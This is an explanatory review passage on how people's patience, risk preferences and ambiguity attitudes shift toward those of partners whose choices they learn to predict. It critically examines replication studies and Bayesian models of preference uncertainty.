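The behavioural result has held up in larger samples, at least for patient partners. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* (Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest replications, using a task based on Garvert's original program. Participants chose for themselves, then for a simulated partner, then for themselves, then for a second partner, and then for themselves again. One partner was usually more patient than the participant and the other more impulsive.

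In block 3 of Garvert and colleagues' original study, participants switched between choosing for themselves and choosing for the partner. If they absent-mindedly chose for the partner on a few of their own trials, this could have looked like a change in their own preferences. Thomas and colleagues measured people's own preferences in separate blocks of 30 or 50 choices, where such mistakes should be rarer.

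They measured how far the probability distribution over a participant's log K had moved, counting movement toward the partner as positive, instead of using Garvert's ratio. The table gives the effect size in standard deviations (d).

| Sample in Thomas and colleagues | More patient partner | More impulsive partner |
|---|---|---|
| 48 people in Oxford | d = 0.62, p < 0.001 | d = 0.31, p = 0.046 |
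| 98 people at Royal Holloway, University of London | d = 0.37, p < 0.001 | d = 0.13, p = 0.32 |

Both samples moved toward patient partners. The evidence of movement toward impulsive partners is borderline in the first sample and absent in the second. People may be readier to copy patience than impatience, but a general drift toward patience during the session would produce the same pattern. It would add to the shift toward a patient partner and subtract from the shift toward an impulsive one. In the larger sample, the average scores were 0.90 for patient partners and 0.31 for impulsive ones. If the drift was the same size in both cases, the partner's influence would be about 0.6 and the drift about 0.3. This calculation is rough because the scores are not on a linear scale, but it suggests that drift alone would not explain the results.

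Moutoussis and colleagues also found that participants became slightly more patient overall in their study of 738 young people. Most participants shifted toward the partner's preferences without going past them. The researchers could not explain the overall increase in patience, but suggest that it might reflect practice, a return toward the average, or a stigma attached to impatience. This study and Thomas's each share at least one author with the 2015 paper, so they are not fully independent replications.

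Seeing what others choose may not be enough to change a person's discount rate. *Impulsive Social Influence Increases Impulsive Choices on a Temporal Discounting Task* reports that young adults who saw their peers choose smaller, sooner rewards chose such rewards more often. Their fitted discount rates did not change, however, and the researchers concluded that peers had prompted occasional impulsive choices without affecting more stable patterns of decision-making. These participants observed their peers' choices, whereas Garvert and colleagues' participants had to predict others' choices, which may explain the different results.

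### Did people know they were changing?

Garvert and colleagues suggest that most participants did not decide to change their preferences, and that the shift results from brain changes that people "are not consciously aware of". They infer this from the imaging results and from the finding that people shifted toward a computer's choices but did not shift after the sorting task. None of these results measures awareness, since a brain region can change whether or not the person notices, and someone could deliberately try out a computer's way of choosing.

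At the end of the session, Thomas and colleagues asked participants in the Royal Holloway sample, "Did you notice yourself changing your choices throughout the experiment?" Of the 74 who answered, 57% said yes. Those who noticed did not shift significantly more or less than those who didn't, which would be surprising if the shift depended on a conscious decision. Only 40% of those asked had believed that the partners were real people, and the believers and the sceptics shifted by similar amounts. In both comparisons the statistical evidence for "no difference" was weak, so awareness or belief could still have a modest effect.

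The question about noticing was also imprecise. Participants answered it after a second choice task and a set of questionnaires, and some may have been thinking of that task or of the choices they had made for their partners. It didn't ask whether they had meant to change or what they thought had caused the change. Someone who answered yes may have noticed their own choices changing without intending the change or connecting it to the partner.

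## Does the same happen with risk, and are some people moved more than others?

People's taste for risk also moves toward that of someone whose choices they have learned to predict. Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences*, showed this with 24 volunteers, who repeatedly chose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that could pay more. On some trials they chose for themselves, on some they watched a peer choose, and on others they predicted the peer's choice, with a cash prize for being right. According to Caltech, where the researchers worked, the peer was really a computer algorithm, and participants never saw how a gamble turned out, so they could learn only what the peer liked.

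Live Science's *Risky Behavior Is 'Contagious,' Study Finds* reports that most participants preferred the safe $10 when choosing on their own. They gambled more after watching a risk-taker and less after watching someone cautious. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) used this result to plan their own study, *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*. They calculated that 15 people per condition would give them an 80% chance of detecting such a shift, which implies a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations if they assumed the usual two-sided test.

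Suzuki and colleagues also looked at what had changed in the brain. They measured a gamble's risk as the standard deviation of its payoff, which can differ between gambles with the same expected value. A 50% chance of $24 and a 25% chance of $48 both have an expected value of $12, but their standard deviations are $12 and about $21. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, rose with the gamble's risk. After participants had watched a peer, this response to risk changed along with their choices, while the brain's response to expected value did not.

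We would expect this if participants had changed the weight they gave to risk. If they had instead come to believe that gambles paid better than they had thought, their response to expected value should have changed too. But with 24 people, the study could easily have missed such a change, and a scan can't show whether the caudate altered people's choices or merely changed along with them. Suzuki and colleagues also found that people shifted more if their caudate was more closely coupled with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that was active while they learned the peer's preferences. Garvert and colleagues had traced the shift in patience to a different frontal region, so the findings are more consistent about the behaviour than about its cause in the brain.

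### Cautious partners and risk-seeking ones

Pan and colleagues asked whether cautious and risk-seeking partners are equally influential. On each trial, participants at Peking University received a sum such as 40 yuan. They could keep part of it for certain, say 20, or gamble on keeping all of it or nothing, with the odds shown on a pie chart. The researchers measured taste for risk with a power utility function:

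U = p × r^α

Here r is the amount, p is the chance of getting it, and α is the person's taste for risk. To someone with an α of 1, a 50% chance of 40 yuan is worth the same as 20 yuan for certain. An α below 1 makes a person cautious, and an α above 1 makes them risk-seeking. The simulated cautious partner had an α of 0.68, which made the same gamble worth about 14 yuan for certain, and it gambled on roughly 25% of trials. The risk-seeking partner had an α of 1.87, which made the gamble worth about 28 yuan, and it gambled on roughly 75% of trials.

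The 40 participants in the first experiment chose alone in sessions 1 and 3. In sessions 2 and 4, they alternated between choosing for themselves, watching a partner choose and predicting that partner's choices, with a cautious partner in one session and a risk-seeking partner in the other. Their α moved 0.99 standard deviations toward the cautious partner and 0.69 toward the risk-seeking partner, and both shifts were highly significant.

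Some participants saw the safe option described as keeping 20 of their 40 yuan, while others saw it described as losing 20. The cautious partner had the stronger pull with both wordings when the researchers divided each shift by the distance to the partner, much as Garvert and colleagues had done. Without that adjustment, the cautious partner produced the larger shift only in the group that saw a loss. People in that group gambled more to begin with, so they were further from the cautious partner and had more room to move.

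The researchers also measured how much more people shifted when they started further from their partner. A slope of 0.45 means that someone who starts one unit further from the partner moves 0.45 units more. The table gives these slopes, with 95% intervals, for all four samples, including two in which people faced unknown odds.

| Sample in Pan and colleagues | Cautious partner | Adventurous partner | Difference |
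|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, 40 people | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.66) | 0.07 (−0.20 to 0.33) | p = 0.028 |
| Risk, replication, 61 people | 0.43 (0.29 to 0.56) | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.32) | p = 0.015 |
| Ambiguity, 56 people | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.36 to 0.68) | not significant |
| Ambiguity, replication, 62 people | 0.68 (0.37 to 0.98) | 0.47 (0.26 to 0.68) | p = 0.26 |

On average, people moved toward risk-seeking partners, even though the slopes for these partners were low. The slopes were low because people who started far from the partner moved little more than those who started close.

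Noise alone can produce a positive slope, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on a second test. If nobody were influenced, the expected slope would be 1 minus the test-retest correlation, or 0.3 for a test with a correlation of 0.7. But noise should raise the slopes for both partners about equally, so it doesn't explain why the slopes differ. It also can't make a whole group move toward a cautious partner and then toward a risk-seeking one, so the average shifts are better evidence of influence than the slopes.

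The gap might also come from the α scale. A risk-neutral person is 0.32 from the cautious partner's α and 0.87 from the risk-seeking partner's, so the same shift is a much larger fraction of the distance to the cautious partner. Measured by the value of the 40-yuan gamble, the two distances are more alike, at about 6 yuan and 8 yuan. Pan and colleagues repeated their ratio analysis with a measure based on how often people gambled, and the cautious partner still influenced people more.

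They then repeated the experiment with 61 new people, having registered their sample size and exclusion rules in advance. This time the partners' choices were recordings of two real people from the earlier experiments, rather than simulations. Participants in the first experiment had also been told that their partners were real, so the experience was much the same for them. After every short block, the researchers also asked participants whether they had just been choosing for themselves, watching or predicting. Participants answered correctly 99.4% of the time, so their choices are unlikely to have shifted just because they lost track of whom they were choosing for. The cautious partner again influenced participants more.

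Pan and colleagues suggest that people think carefully about cautious choices and quickly dismiss risky ones. Their evidence is that after watching the risk-seeking partner, participants who had started further from that partner made their own choices faster, while distance from the cautious partner had no significant effect on speed. A simpler explanation is that cautious people may find these choices easier. The participants furthest from a risk-seeking partner are the most cautious, and so are those closest to a cautious partner. In both conditions, and again in the replication, the estimates point toward cautious people answering faster, although the effect was significant only with the risk-seeking partner.

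### When the odds are unknown

A pie chart tells people the odds. Economists call a choice risky when people know the probabilities and ambiguous when they don't, and someone can be comfortable with one and not the other. In their second experiment, Pan and colleagues covered part of the pie chart with a grey mask on half of the gambles. They extended the formula to allow for this:

U = (p + β × A/2) × r^α

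A is the share of the chart under the mask, and β is the person's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the mask covers half the chart. The true chance of winning was 50% for every masked gamble, and someone with a β of 0 would treat this one as a 50% chance. The partner who disliked ambiguity (β = −0.83) treated it as a 29% chance, and the partner who liked ambiguity (β = 0.83) treated it as a 71% chance. The researchers made the first partner slightly risk-seeking and the second slightly risk-averse, so that participants would have to learn attitudes to risk and ambiguity separately.

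The 56 participants moved toward their partners' attitudes to ambiguity, by 0.78 standard deviations with the "keep" wording and 0.55 with the "lose" wording. Neither partner clearly influenced participants more than the other, and the replication with 62 people gave the same result.

It is harder to tell whether these were changes of taste. In the formula, β changes the probability that a person acts on, so a higher β could mean that someone has come to like the unknown or has become more optimistic about what is under the mask. A partner who keeps choosing masked gambles might cause such optimism by seeming to know something. Pan and colleagues told participants that the partners knew no more about the task than they did, which makes the optimism explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The risk experiment avoids this problem because participants could see the odds.

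The evidence that ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-seeking partners are equally influential is also weak. When the researchers combined the two ambiguity samples, the data were only about 1.2 times as likely without an asymmetry as with one. They estimated that they would need about 154 people per condition, five times as many as they recruited, to detect an asymmetry of the size they had seen. They have better evidence that the asymmetry is larger for risk than for ambiguity, because they tested that difference directly in all 219 participants and found it highly significant.

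### Older adults and impulsive partners

Age seems to affect which partners people follow. Earlier work had suggested that susceptibility to influence falls during adolescence, but researchers knew little about what happens in old age. Su and colleagues compared 76 adults aged 18 to 36 with 78 aged 60 to 80 on the money-now-or-later task. Each participant learned about one partner more patient than they were and another more impulsive.

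The older adults moved further toward impulsive partners than the young adults did (r = 0.22, p = 0.008). The difference was modest, as a randomly chosen older adult would have moved further than a randomly chosen young adult about 63% of the time. The two groups moved by similar amounts toward patient partners. The older adults moved about equally toward both kinds of partner, while the young adults moved toward patient partners but, on average, not toward impulsive ones.

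The difference between the age groups was not due to the older adults learning the impulsive partners' preferences better. They predicted those partners' choices correctly 82% of the time, compared with 83% for the young adults. For patient partners, the figures were 85% and 86%. Despite similar accuracy, the older adults were less confident in what they had learned. The two groups started with similar discount rates, and adjusting for differences in starting rates did not change the result.

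People who predicted a partner more accurately did not move significantly further toward that partner in either age group. Pan and colleagues found no such link for risk or ambiguity either. Thomas and colleagues tested the link separately for patient and impulsive partners in two samples, and only one of the four correlations was significant, at 0.27. People evidently need to learn something about a partner before they can shift toward them, but beyond that, understanding a partner well doesn't seem to make people much more likely to follow them.

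### Looking for susceptible people

Researchers have had little success finding personality traits that predict who will shift. Thomas and colleagues expected autistic people to shift less, partly because earlier research suggested that they process surprises about other people differently. But the 12 autistic adults and 12 matched participants they tested did not differ significantly in how well they learned or how far they shifted. A sizeable difference could go undetected in groups this small, but autistic traits didn't predict the shift in the two larger non-autistic samples either.

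Su and colleagues gave their participants questionnaires about empathy, apathy, autistic traits, psychopathic traits and difficulty identifying feelings, and reduced the answers to three factors. Older adults who reported more emotional empathy and motivation moved further toward impulsive partners (r = 0.29), and those with more autistic traits and difficulty identifying feelings moved further toward patient ones (r = 0.34). Neither link appeared among the young adults. The researchers corrected for testing three factors at a time, but they tested each factor in two age groups and with two kinds of partner, making twelve correlations, so these two results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Empathy is also a poor explanation for the difference between the age groups, because the older adults scored lower on that factor than the young ones.

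Part of the difficulty is that a shift is the difference between two noisy scores, and so contains the noise of both. If the scores vary equally across people before and after, the reliability of the difference is:

reliability of the shift = (reliability of the test − correlation between the two scores) / (1 − correlation between the two scores)

Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8, which is good, and people's scores before and after meeting a partner correlate at 0.7. The reliability of their shifts is then 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so two thirds of the measured variation in how far people moved is noise. If a trait's true correlation with susceptibility were 0.5, its correlation with the measured shifts would be about 0.29. An experiment can therefore give good evidence that a group shifted but little evidence about which of its members are easily influenced.

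The same problem makes it hard to tell whether some people are suggestible in general. In Pan and colleagues' ambiguity experiment, shifts in participants' attitudes to ambiguity were almost unrelated to shifts in their taste for risk (r = 0.12). People who are easily influenced about one may be no more easily influenced about the other. But the partners' tastes for risk were close to neutral, so participants' own tastes for risk shifted little, and noise would have hidden much of any real relationship.

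### Do people simply average their tastes with a partner's?

Perhaps the simplest account of all these shifts is that people mix a little of the partner's taste into their own:

taste after = (1 − w) × taste before + w × partner's taste

The weight w might be 0.2 for one person and 0.4 for another, but it doesn't depend on whether the partner is more or less cautious than that person. Two partners who are equally far away in opposite directions should therefore move the person by the same amount.

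This account fits the ambiguity results and the older adults reasonably well. It doesn't fit the risk experiments, where cautious partners had more influence in both samples, or Su and colleagues' young adults, who followed only patient partners. Thomas and colleagues' results are mixed, as patient partners had significantly more influence than impatient ones in the Oxford sample (p = 0.048) but not in the larger Royal Holloway sample (p = 0.12). So there is no general rule that people are drawn toward caution and patience, but where one type of partner has had more influence, it has been the cautious or patient one.

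As with patience, a general drift could produce the same pattern if people grow a little more cautious each time they repeat a set of gambles. Pan and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no group that repeated the choices without a partner. If shifts varied equally in the two conditions, the results of their first experiment would fit an influence of about 0.84 standard deviations and a drift of about 0.15. Most of the movement would then be real influence, even if drift caused the asymmetry in average shifts.

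Drift matters more for the comparison between age groups. If young adults became more patient during the session and older adults did not, the young would seem to resist impulsive partners even if both groups were equally open to influence. Su and colleagues' main finding could then partly reflect a difference in how the two groups respond to repeating the task. Having a control group of each age do the task three times without meeting a partner would show whether they do differ in this way.

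If the asymmetry is real, a group whose members met equal numbers of cautious and risk-seeking partners would become more cautious on average. Under simple averaging, the group's average risk preference would not change.

People may also give more weight to partners who seem like them. Su and colleagues' participants rated themselves about 1.2 points more similar to the patient partner than to the impulsive one, on a scale from 0 to 10, although the computer had aimed to place the two equally far from them. They gave these ratings after the task, though, when many had already moved toward the patient partner, so the shift may have caused the feeling of similarity. Pan and colleagues argue against similarity as an explanation because their participants tended to move more toward partners whose tastes differed more from their own. But people who simply averaged their tastes with a partner's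 would also move more toward more distant partners, so that finding doesn't show that people give dissimilar partners more weight.

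## Why might another person's choices count as evidence about one's own tastes?

People who average their tastes with a partner's must give the partner's tastes some weight, w, but the averaging rule doesn't specify how large w should be. Moutoussis and colleagues derive w from the idea that people are uncertain of their own tastes. If Anna isn't sure how much she minds waiting, the choices of someone like her are evidence about it. The less sure she is, and the more alike she thinks they are, the more weight she should give that evidence.

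We may know our own tastes less well than most of us feel we do. Anna has probably never had to work out how much less £100 is worth to her if it comes in 30 days, and she might answer differently on different days. Someone who has never eaten an olive also doesn't know whether they would like one, but they can learn something from whether a sister who shares most of their tastes likes olives.

### Updating a belief

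Bayesian updating is a rule for changing beliefs given evidence. For each possibility, you multiply how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Then you rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that she is impatient and an 80% chance that she and her friend Ben are alike in this respect. She then learns that Ben is impatient. The probability that both are impatient was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that Ben is impatient but Anna is patient was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. She should now be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% confident that she is impatient. If she had started out 90% sure that she was patient, her confidence that she is impatient would rise from 10% to only 31%. If Ben were equally likely to be like her or unlike her, she would learn nothing about herself from his impatience.

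Patience is a matter of degree, so Moutoussis and colleagues describe a person's belief about their taste as a normal distribution over k, the natural logarithm of K. The distribution's mean, m, is the person's best guess, and its standard deviation, u, is their preference uncertainty.

The best way to combine two normal estimates of the same quantity is to average them, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If one estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 2, their precisions are 1 and 1/4, so the first gets 80% of the weight. The precisions add up, so the combined estimate is more certain than either one alone.

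### How a partner's taste bears on Anna's

Anna's belief about herself is one of the two estimates. To get the other from her partner's choices, the model assumes that both people belong to some group with an average taste, k_group, and that each differs from the average by a random amount:

k_Anna = k_group + e_Anna

k_partner = k_group + e_partner

Both random amounts have the same standard deviation, σr, which is the reference dispersion. Anna doesn't know the group's average, but subtracting one line from the other removes it:

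k_Anna − k_partner = e_Anna − e_partner

The variances of independent random amounts add up, so this difference has a variance of 2σr². If Anna knew her partner's taste exactly, it would be an estimate of her own taste with that variance. She actually has to infer it from the partner's choices, which adds a further variance, σo². The partner's taste therefore enters the average with a precision of (2σr² + σo²)⁻¹, against 1/u² for her own belief. As a share of the total, the partner's weight is:

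w = u² / (u² + 2σr² + σo²)

Her new best guess is (1 − w) × m + w × k_partner, which is the same averaging rule as before, but with an explanation for w.

On this account, the partner's choices matter only as evidence of the average tastes of people like Anna. If she already knew that average, she would learn nothing about her own tastes from one more group member's choices. The model assumes she starts with no idea of the average, which is a strong assumption about an adult who has spent years watching other people spend and save.

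### Anna meets an impatient partner

The typical fitted values in the study were about 1.2 for preference uncertainty and 1.13 for reference dispersion. Suppose these are Anna's values, and that she has learned the partner's taste perfectly, so σo is 0. Her K is 0.010. The partner's is ten times higher, a gap of 2.3 on the natural log scale. The partner's weight is:

w = 1.2² / (1.2² + 2 × 1.13²) = 1.44 / 3.99 = 0.36

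Anna's k rises by 0.36 × 2.3, or about 0.83, which multiplies her K by 2.3, to about 0.023. The £100 in 30 days was worth about £77 to her and is now worth about £59. Her uncertainty also falls, because the precisions add up to 1/1.44 + 1/2.55 = 1.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.96.

Moutoussis and colleagues call u a standard deviation in some places and a variance in others. The calculation above treats it as a standard deviation, as Su and colleagues do in their version of the model. If 1.2 were a variance, the partner's weight would be only slightly lower, at 0.32 instead of 0.36.

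The table shows what happens to Anna, with the same partner, when one of the two numbers changes.

| Preference uncertainty | Reference dispersion | Partner's weight | Anna's new K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.012 |

Halving Anna's uncertainty about her own taste cuts the partner's weight by about two thirds. Her uncertainty about the partner's taste matters much less. If her estimate of it had a standard deviation of 0.8, the weight would fall only from 0.36 to 0.31, because she is mostly unsure whether the partner resembles her. This may be why people who predicted their partners more accurately barely shifted more than others.

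The last row uses 2.7 because that was roughly the spread of tastes among the participants. If they had expected a partner to differ from them as much as a randomly chosen participant would, they should have moved much less than the fitted dispersion of 1.13 predicts. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a partner was especially relevant because the experimenters had asked them to learn about that person. But the fitted dispersion also reflects anything else that makes people move, so a low value could mean that they move further than this kind of learning would justify.

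### Inconsistent answers as a sign of uncertainty

To test the model, researchers must measure how unsure people are of their tastes. Moutoussis and colleagues infer this from how much a person's choices vary. They assume that each time Anna faces a choice, she draws a value of K at random from her belief about herself and acts on it without error. She waits if that K is below the value at which the two offers would be equally good.

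For £80 today or £100 in 30 days, that value is 0.0083. With a typical K of 0.010, Anna would wait about 44% of the time if the uncertainty is 1.2 and about 38% of the time if it is 0.6.

The softmax rule explains the same inconsistency differently. It gives Anna a single fixed K and adds noise after she has compared the options. The two explanations make different predictions when the stakes change. If Anna is unsure of her K, she should be just as inconsistent when choosing between £8 now and £10 later as between £80 now and £100 later, because only the ratio of the amounts matters. Under the softmax rule with T = 1, she would wait about 42% of the time for the small amounts and only 4% of the time for the large ones, because the difference in value between her options grows from 30p to £3, which is enough to outweigh the noise.

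Moutoussis and colleagues fitted both models to the choices 738 participants made before meeting a partner. The uncertain-taste model fitted better for 64% of the participants. It also removed a pattern in the softmax results, where more impatient people seemed to choose more randomly (r = 0.55) for no obvious reason. Under the uncertain-taste model, impatience and uncertainty were unrelated (r = −0.03).

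The advantage per person was tiny. The average log-likelihoods were −23.8 and −24.3 over 60 choices, so the models gave participants' choices typical probabilities of about 67.3% and 66.7%. Across 738 people this adds up to strong evidence about the group, but it is weak evidence about any one person. Su and colleagues later found that the uncertain-taste model also did better for their 154 adults. They tested their method on simulated people with known tastes and uncertainty, and recovered both well, with correlations above 0.85.

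A better fit doesn't prove that people are uncertain. A person's K might vary from moment to moment with mood or attention, and the same formula would describe their choices. The model also misdescribes people who always give the same kind of answer. It assigned almost no uncertainty to the forty participants who always took the larger reward or always took the sooner one, though perhaps no offer came close to making them hesitate.

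Noise may also affect both preferences and responses at once. According to *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (2017), combining variable preferences with response errors can systematically distort choices, because the average value of an option differs from its value at the average taste. If Anna's K varies around 0.010 with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale, the delayed £100 is worth about £72 to her on average, but £77 at her typical K. An analyst who allows for only one source of noise could therefore misjudge both her patience and her uncertainty.

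### Did the more uncertain people shift more?

In the main test, the simulated partner's K was again either ten times or one tenth the participant's own. The vast majority of participants moved toward the partner's K without passing it, as the model predicts.

People with greater uncertainty shifted further (r = 0.61, holding reference dispersion constant), and people with greater reference dispersion shifted less (r = −0.56, holding uncertainty constant). These correlations are large for psychology, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests because the researchers estimated each person's uncertainty and dispersion from all of that person's choices, including those made after meeting the partner.

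Suppose Anna's choices move a long way toward her partner's. The model can explain this mainly by raising its estimate of her uncertainty or by lowering its estimate of reference dispersion, which makes the partner more relevant. Either way, the predicted correlations with the size of the shift will appear across many people. The correlation for reference dispersion is more doubtful, because that estimate depends on hardly anything except the shift itself. The uncertainty estimate also has to match how variable Anna's choices were before she met the partner, so its correlation with the shift is more informative.

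The shift seems to have affected the estimates. People with a more patient partner had a mean uncertainty of 1.27 and a mean dispersion of 1.06, compared with 1.11 and 1.21 for people with a more impatient partner. A person's uncertainty before meeting a partner should not depend on which partner they are about to meet. Impatient people were somewhat more likely to get a patient partner, but impatience was unrelated to uncertainty in the first set of choices. Moutoussis and colleagues acknowledge that the model fits the overall drift toward patience by adjusting uncertainty and dispersion. With these averages, the model gives patient partners a weight of about 0.42 and impatient partners a weight of about 0.30, which reproduces the asymmetry but does not explain it.

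The choice of partners causes another problem. To make the encounters realistic, the researchers placed two thirds of partners between the participant and the population average or beyond it in the same direction. On a second test, noise alone would also move people toward the average, and inconsistent people would move furthest. Suppose an inconsistent person's k would drift 0.6 toward the average and a consistent person's 0.15. The drift would partly cancel out because one third of partners were on the other side, but it would still add 0.2 to inconsistent people's average shift toward their partners and 0.05 to consistent people's. More uncertain people would then seem easier to influence even if nobody had paid attention to the partner.

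This can't be the full explanation, because a third of the participants had a partner who was further from the average than they were. If the vast majority of all participants moved toward their partners, at least some of that third must have moved away from the average. But it could explain part of the correlation between uncertainty and shift.

To check whether the model missed any shifts, the researchers also tested a version that let each person's taste jump by any amount after meeting the partner. This version did clearly better for only about 4% of participants. The test was fairly easy for the original model to pass, since with the right dispersion it can produce any movement between none and complete adoption of the partner's taste. Only people whose taste moved away from the partner's or past it would contradict the model.

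Reiter and colleagues tested many of the same people again about a year and a half later. The correlation between uncertainty and the shift was above 0.50 both times, and uncertainty and the shift both declined as the participants grew older. However, they used the same model, so they still estimated uncertainty partly from the shift. They also point out that people could become surer of their preferences because they are less open to influence, rather than the reverse. Experiments that deliberately make people uncertain can address this, and *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence* (2025) reports that uncertainty did make its 166 participants more open to influence.

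### Tastes as beliefs about the best policy

In *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, Devaine and Daunizeau (2017) treat a taste as an uncertain belief about the best way to weigh a cost such as delay, effort or risk. How patient a person should be, for example, depends on how reliably promised rewards arrive. Nobody gets clear feedback about how patient to be, so each person has to rely on inborn leanings and limited experience. On this account, Anna's group could teach her something about what she wants.

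Other people's choices may reflect experiences we haven't had. If Anna's neighbour has become more impatient than Anna, the neighbour may have learned something about waiting that Anna hasn't. Anna can benefit from that knowledge by moving toward the neighbour's attitude, even if she doesn't know what happened to the neighbour.

From these assumptions Devaine and Daunizeau derive a rule for how far a person should move:

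α₂ − α₁ = λ(μt − μ0)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the person's own taste before and after learning about the partner. The person initially expects the partner's taste to be μ0 and estimates it as μt after seeing t of the partner's choices. The learning rate, λ, lies between 0 and 1. When inborn leanings matter very little and both people have learned equally much from experience, λ is one half. The partner's experience is then as informative as one's own, so the best estimate lies midway between the two.

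In this model, people respond to how their partner differs from what they expected. A partner exactly as patient as Anna could therefore make her more patient if she had expected someone less patient. In the model of Moutoussis and colleagues, a partner with the same taste as Anna would make her surer of her taste but wouldn't change it.

The two models also differ about what there is to learn. In one, Anna's taste is a fact about her that she doesn't fully know, while in the other it is her guess about which policy would be best for everyone in the same environment. The second model blurs the line between taste and belief, although the belief is about how to live in general, not whether this experimenter will pay. Neither model settles whether there is a true taste to discover.

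### Expecting other people to be similar

If Anna's taste is her best guess about the right policy, and other people are trying to find the same policy, her taste is also a reasonable first guess about theirs. Devaine and Daunizeau show that she should expect a stranger's taste to lie between her own and the average inborn leaning. The weaker the inborn leanings, the closer her expectation should be to her own taste.

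False-consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how much others resemble oneself. The traditional explanation is that people find it flattering to think others share their values. On the Bayesian account, people start from themselves because it helps them predict others, and they go wrong only if they rely on the resemblance too much. People can also use their own tastes to predict others' in the model of Moutoussis and colleagues. It assumes that two people come from one group, so Anna's taste is evidence about her partner's, just as her partner's is evidence about hers.

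*Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that one's own preferences are a useful starting point for learning someone else's. Thirty-one people learned which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs, with each pair shown 30 times. They made more mistakes where the partner's preferences differed from their own, especially early on, and some of the effect remained after they had stopped improving. Yet in simulations, learners influenced by their own preferences did better on average than learners who were not. People agree about snacks more often than not, so one's own choice predicts another person's better than chance.

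A second group of 30 did the same task without knowing that the answers were anyone's choices. They too tended to guess the snacks they liked. They can't have been reasoning that a partner was probably similar to them, because they didn't know there was a partner. People may simply find it easier to believe that an option they like is the right answer. The Bayesian account predicts a false-consensus bias, but so would this more general habit, so the bias is weaker evidence for the account than it first appears. The group that knew about the partner did make more accurate first guesses, apparently because they allowed for which snacks were popular with other people.

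Devaine and Daunizeau predict that influence should be greatest in people with a moderate false-consensus bias, and smaller at both extremes. People who expect no resemblance to a partner have little reason to learn from the partner's choices, while those who are very confident of a resemblance will learn little because they will attribute surprising choices to error. If Anna is sure that Ben is as patient as she is, and he takes a small reward today, she may conclude that he is erratic rather than impatient.

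### Partners who match and partners who differ

To test these ideas, Devaine and Daunizeau gave 56 people choices about delay, effort and risk. In the effort task, a larger reward required a harder squeeze on a hand grip, up to 90% of the person's maximum force, and participants had to perform the squeeze they chose. They made 40 choices of each kind, then predicted choices they believed a previous participant had made, then repeated their original choices.

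The partners were computer simulations. Each participant met three of them, one for delay, one for effort and one for risk. One partner's taste differed from the participant's, and the other two partners shared the participant's taste. Of those two, one chose consistently and the other made occasional errors. For each of delay, effort and risk, a third of the participants met each type of partner.

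The consistent matched partner is the most useful part of the design because it helps separate influence from noise. Partners who differed were always on the other side of the typical taste, so noise would have moved people toward them even without influence. Noise would have moved people with a matched partner in the same direction, but they had no partner there to follow. Any additional movement among people whose partner differed, compared with those whose partner matched, is therefore evidence of influence. Every partner also chose the low-cost option exactly half the time, so participants could not shift just by copying how often their partner chose it.

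There was strong evidence for false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's tastes. In the first five predictions, people were more accurate about partners whose tastes matched their own than about partners whose tastes differed, but this difference had disappeared by the last five. People's own tastes accounted for 36% of the variation in their initial expectations of a partner's taste for delay, 29% for effort and 38% for risk.

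The evidence for influence was weaker. Overall, people changed more after meeting a partner who differed from them than after meeting a matched one (p = 0.03). But this difference came from people who were initially relatively willing to bear costs and met a less willing partner. People who were initially the most impatient, lazy or cautious changed about as much with a matched partner as with a different one, so noise could account for their whole change. Devaine and Daunizeau attribute this to weaknesses in the design, including comparing different people in the two conditions.

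They also tested the update rule by checking whether people changed more when they estimated that the partner's taste was further from their own. People did, but the estimated difference accounted for only 10% of the variation in change for delay, 6% for effort and 27% for risk. These figures may be too high, because noise in people's first scores can produce such a link without any influence. A second analysis predicted people's final tastes from their estimates of the partner's taste, and accounted for far more of the variation, between 23% and 72%. However, it counted any overlap between the partner's taste and the participant's starting point as the partner's influence. Two of the three partners had the participant's own taste, so participants who kept their original tastes could appear to have been influenced.

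The researchers compared versions of their model and estimated that one with both false consensus and influence best described about 58% of people, while one with false consensus alone best described about 27%. The predicted peak in influence at moderate levels of false consensus was not significant (p = 0.09) until they adjusted for age and gender (p = 0.04). The results support the idea that people both project their tastes onto others and shift their own tastes toward other people's, but they provide little support for the predicted peak, which would best distinguish this model from simpler ones.

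Only 19% of participants reported in a written debriefing that their attitudes had changed, and those who reported a change had not changed more than the rest. Neither model requires people to be aware of what they are learning, so a person could combine the two estimates without thinking of a taste as uncertain.

### Should people become more consistent?

If a partner's choices are evidence about Anna's taste, they should leave her surer of it. In the worked example, her uncertainty fell from 1.2 to 0.96. Inconsistency is a sign of uncertainty in the model, so her choices should become more consistent as well as more impatient. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, use this prediction to test the theory. They reason that people should become more consistent after learning about other people, but not after learning about a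 computer or just repeating the task.

In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues (2023) found in two experiments that people chose more consistently after learning what the majority chose. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with pandas' lives at stake in one experiment and money in the other. They answered every question four times, learned to guess the majority's choices, and then answered every question four times again. The researchers measured inconsistency with entropy, which is 0 if a person always gives the same answer, about 0.81 if they gamble on one or three of the four occasions, and 1 if they gamble on two.

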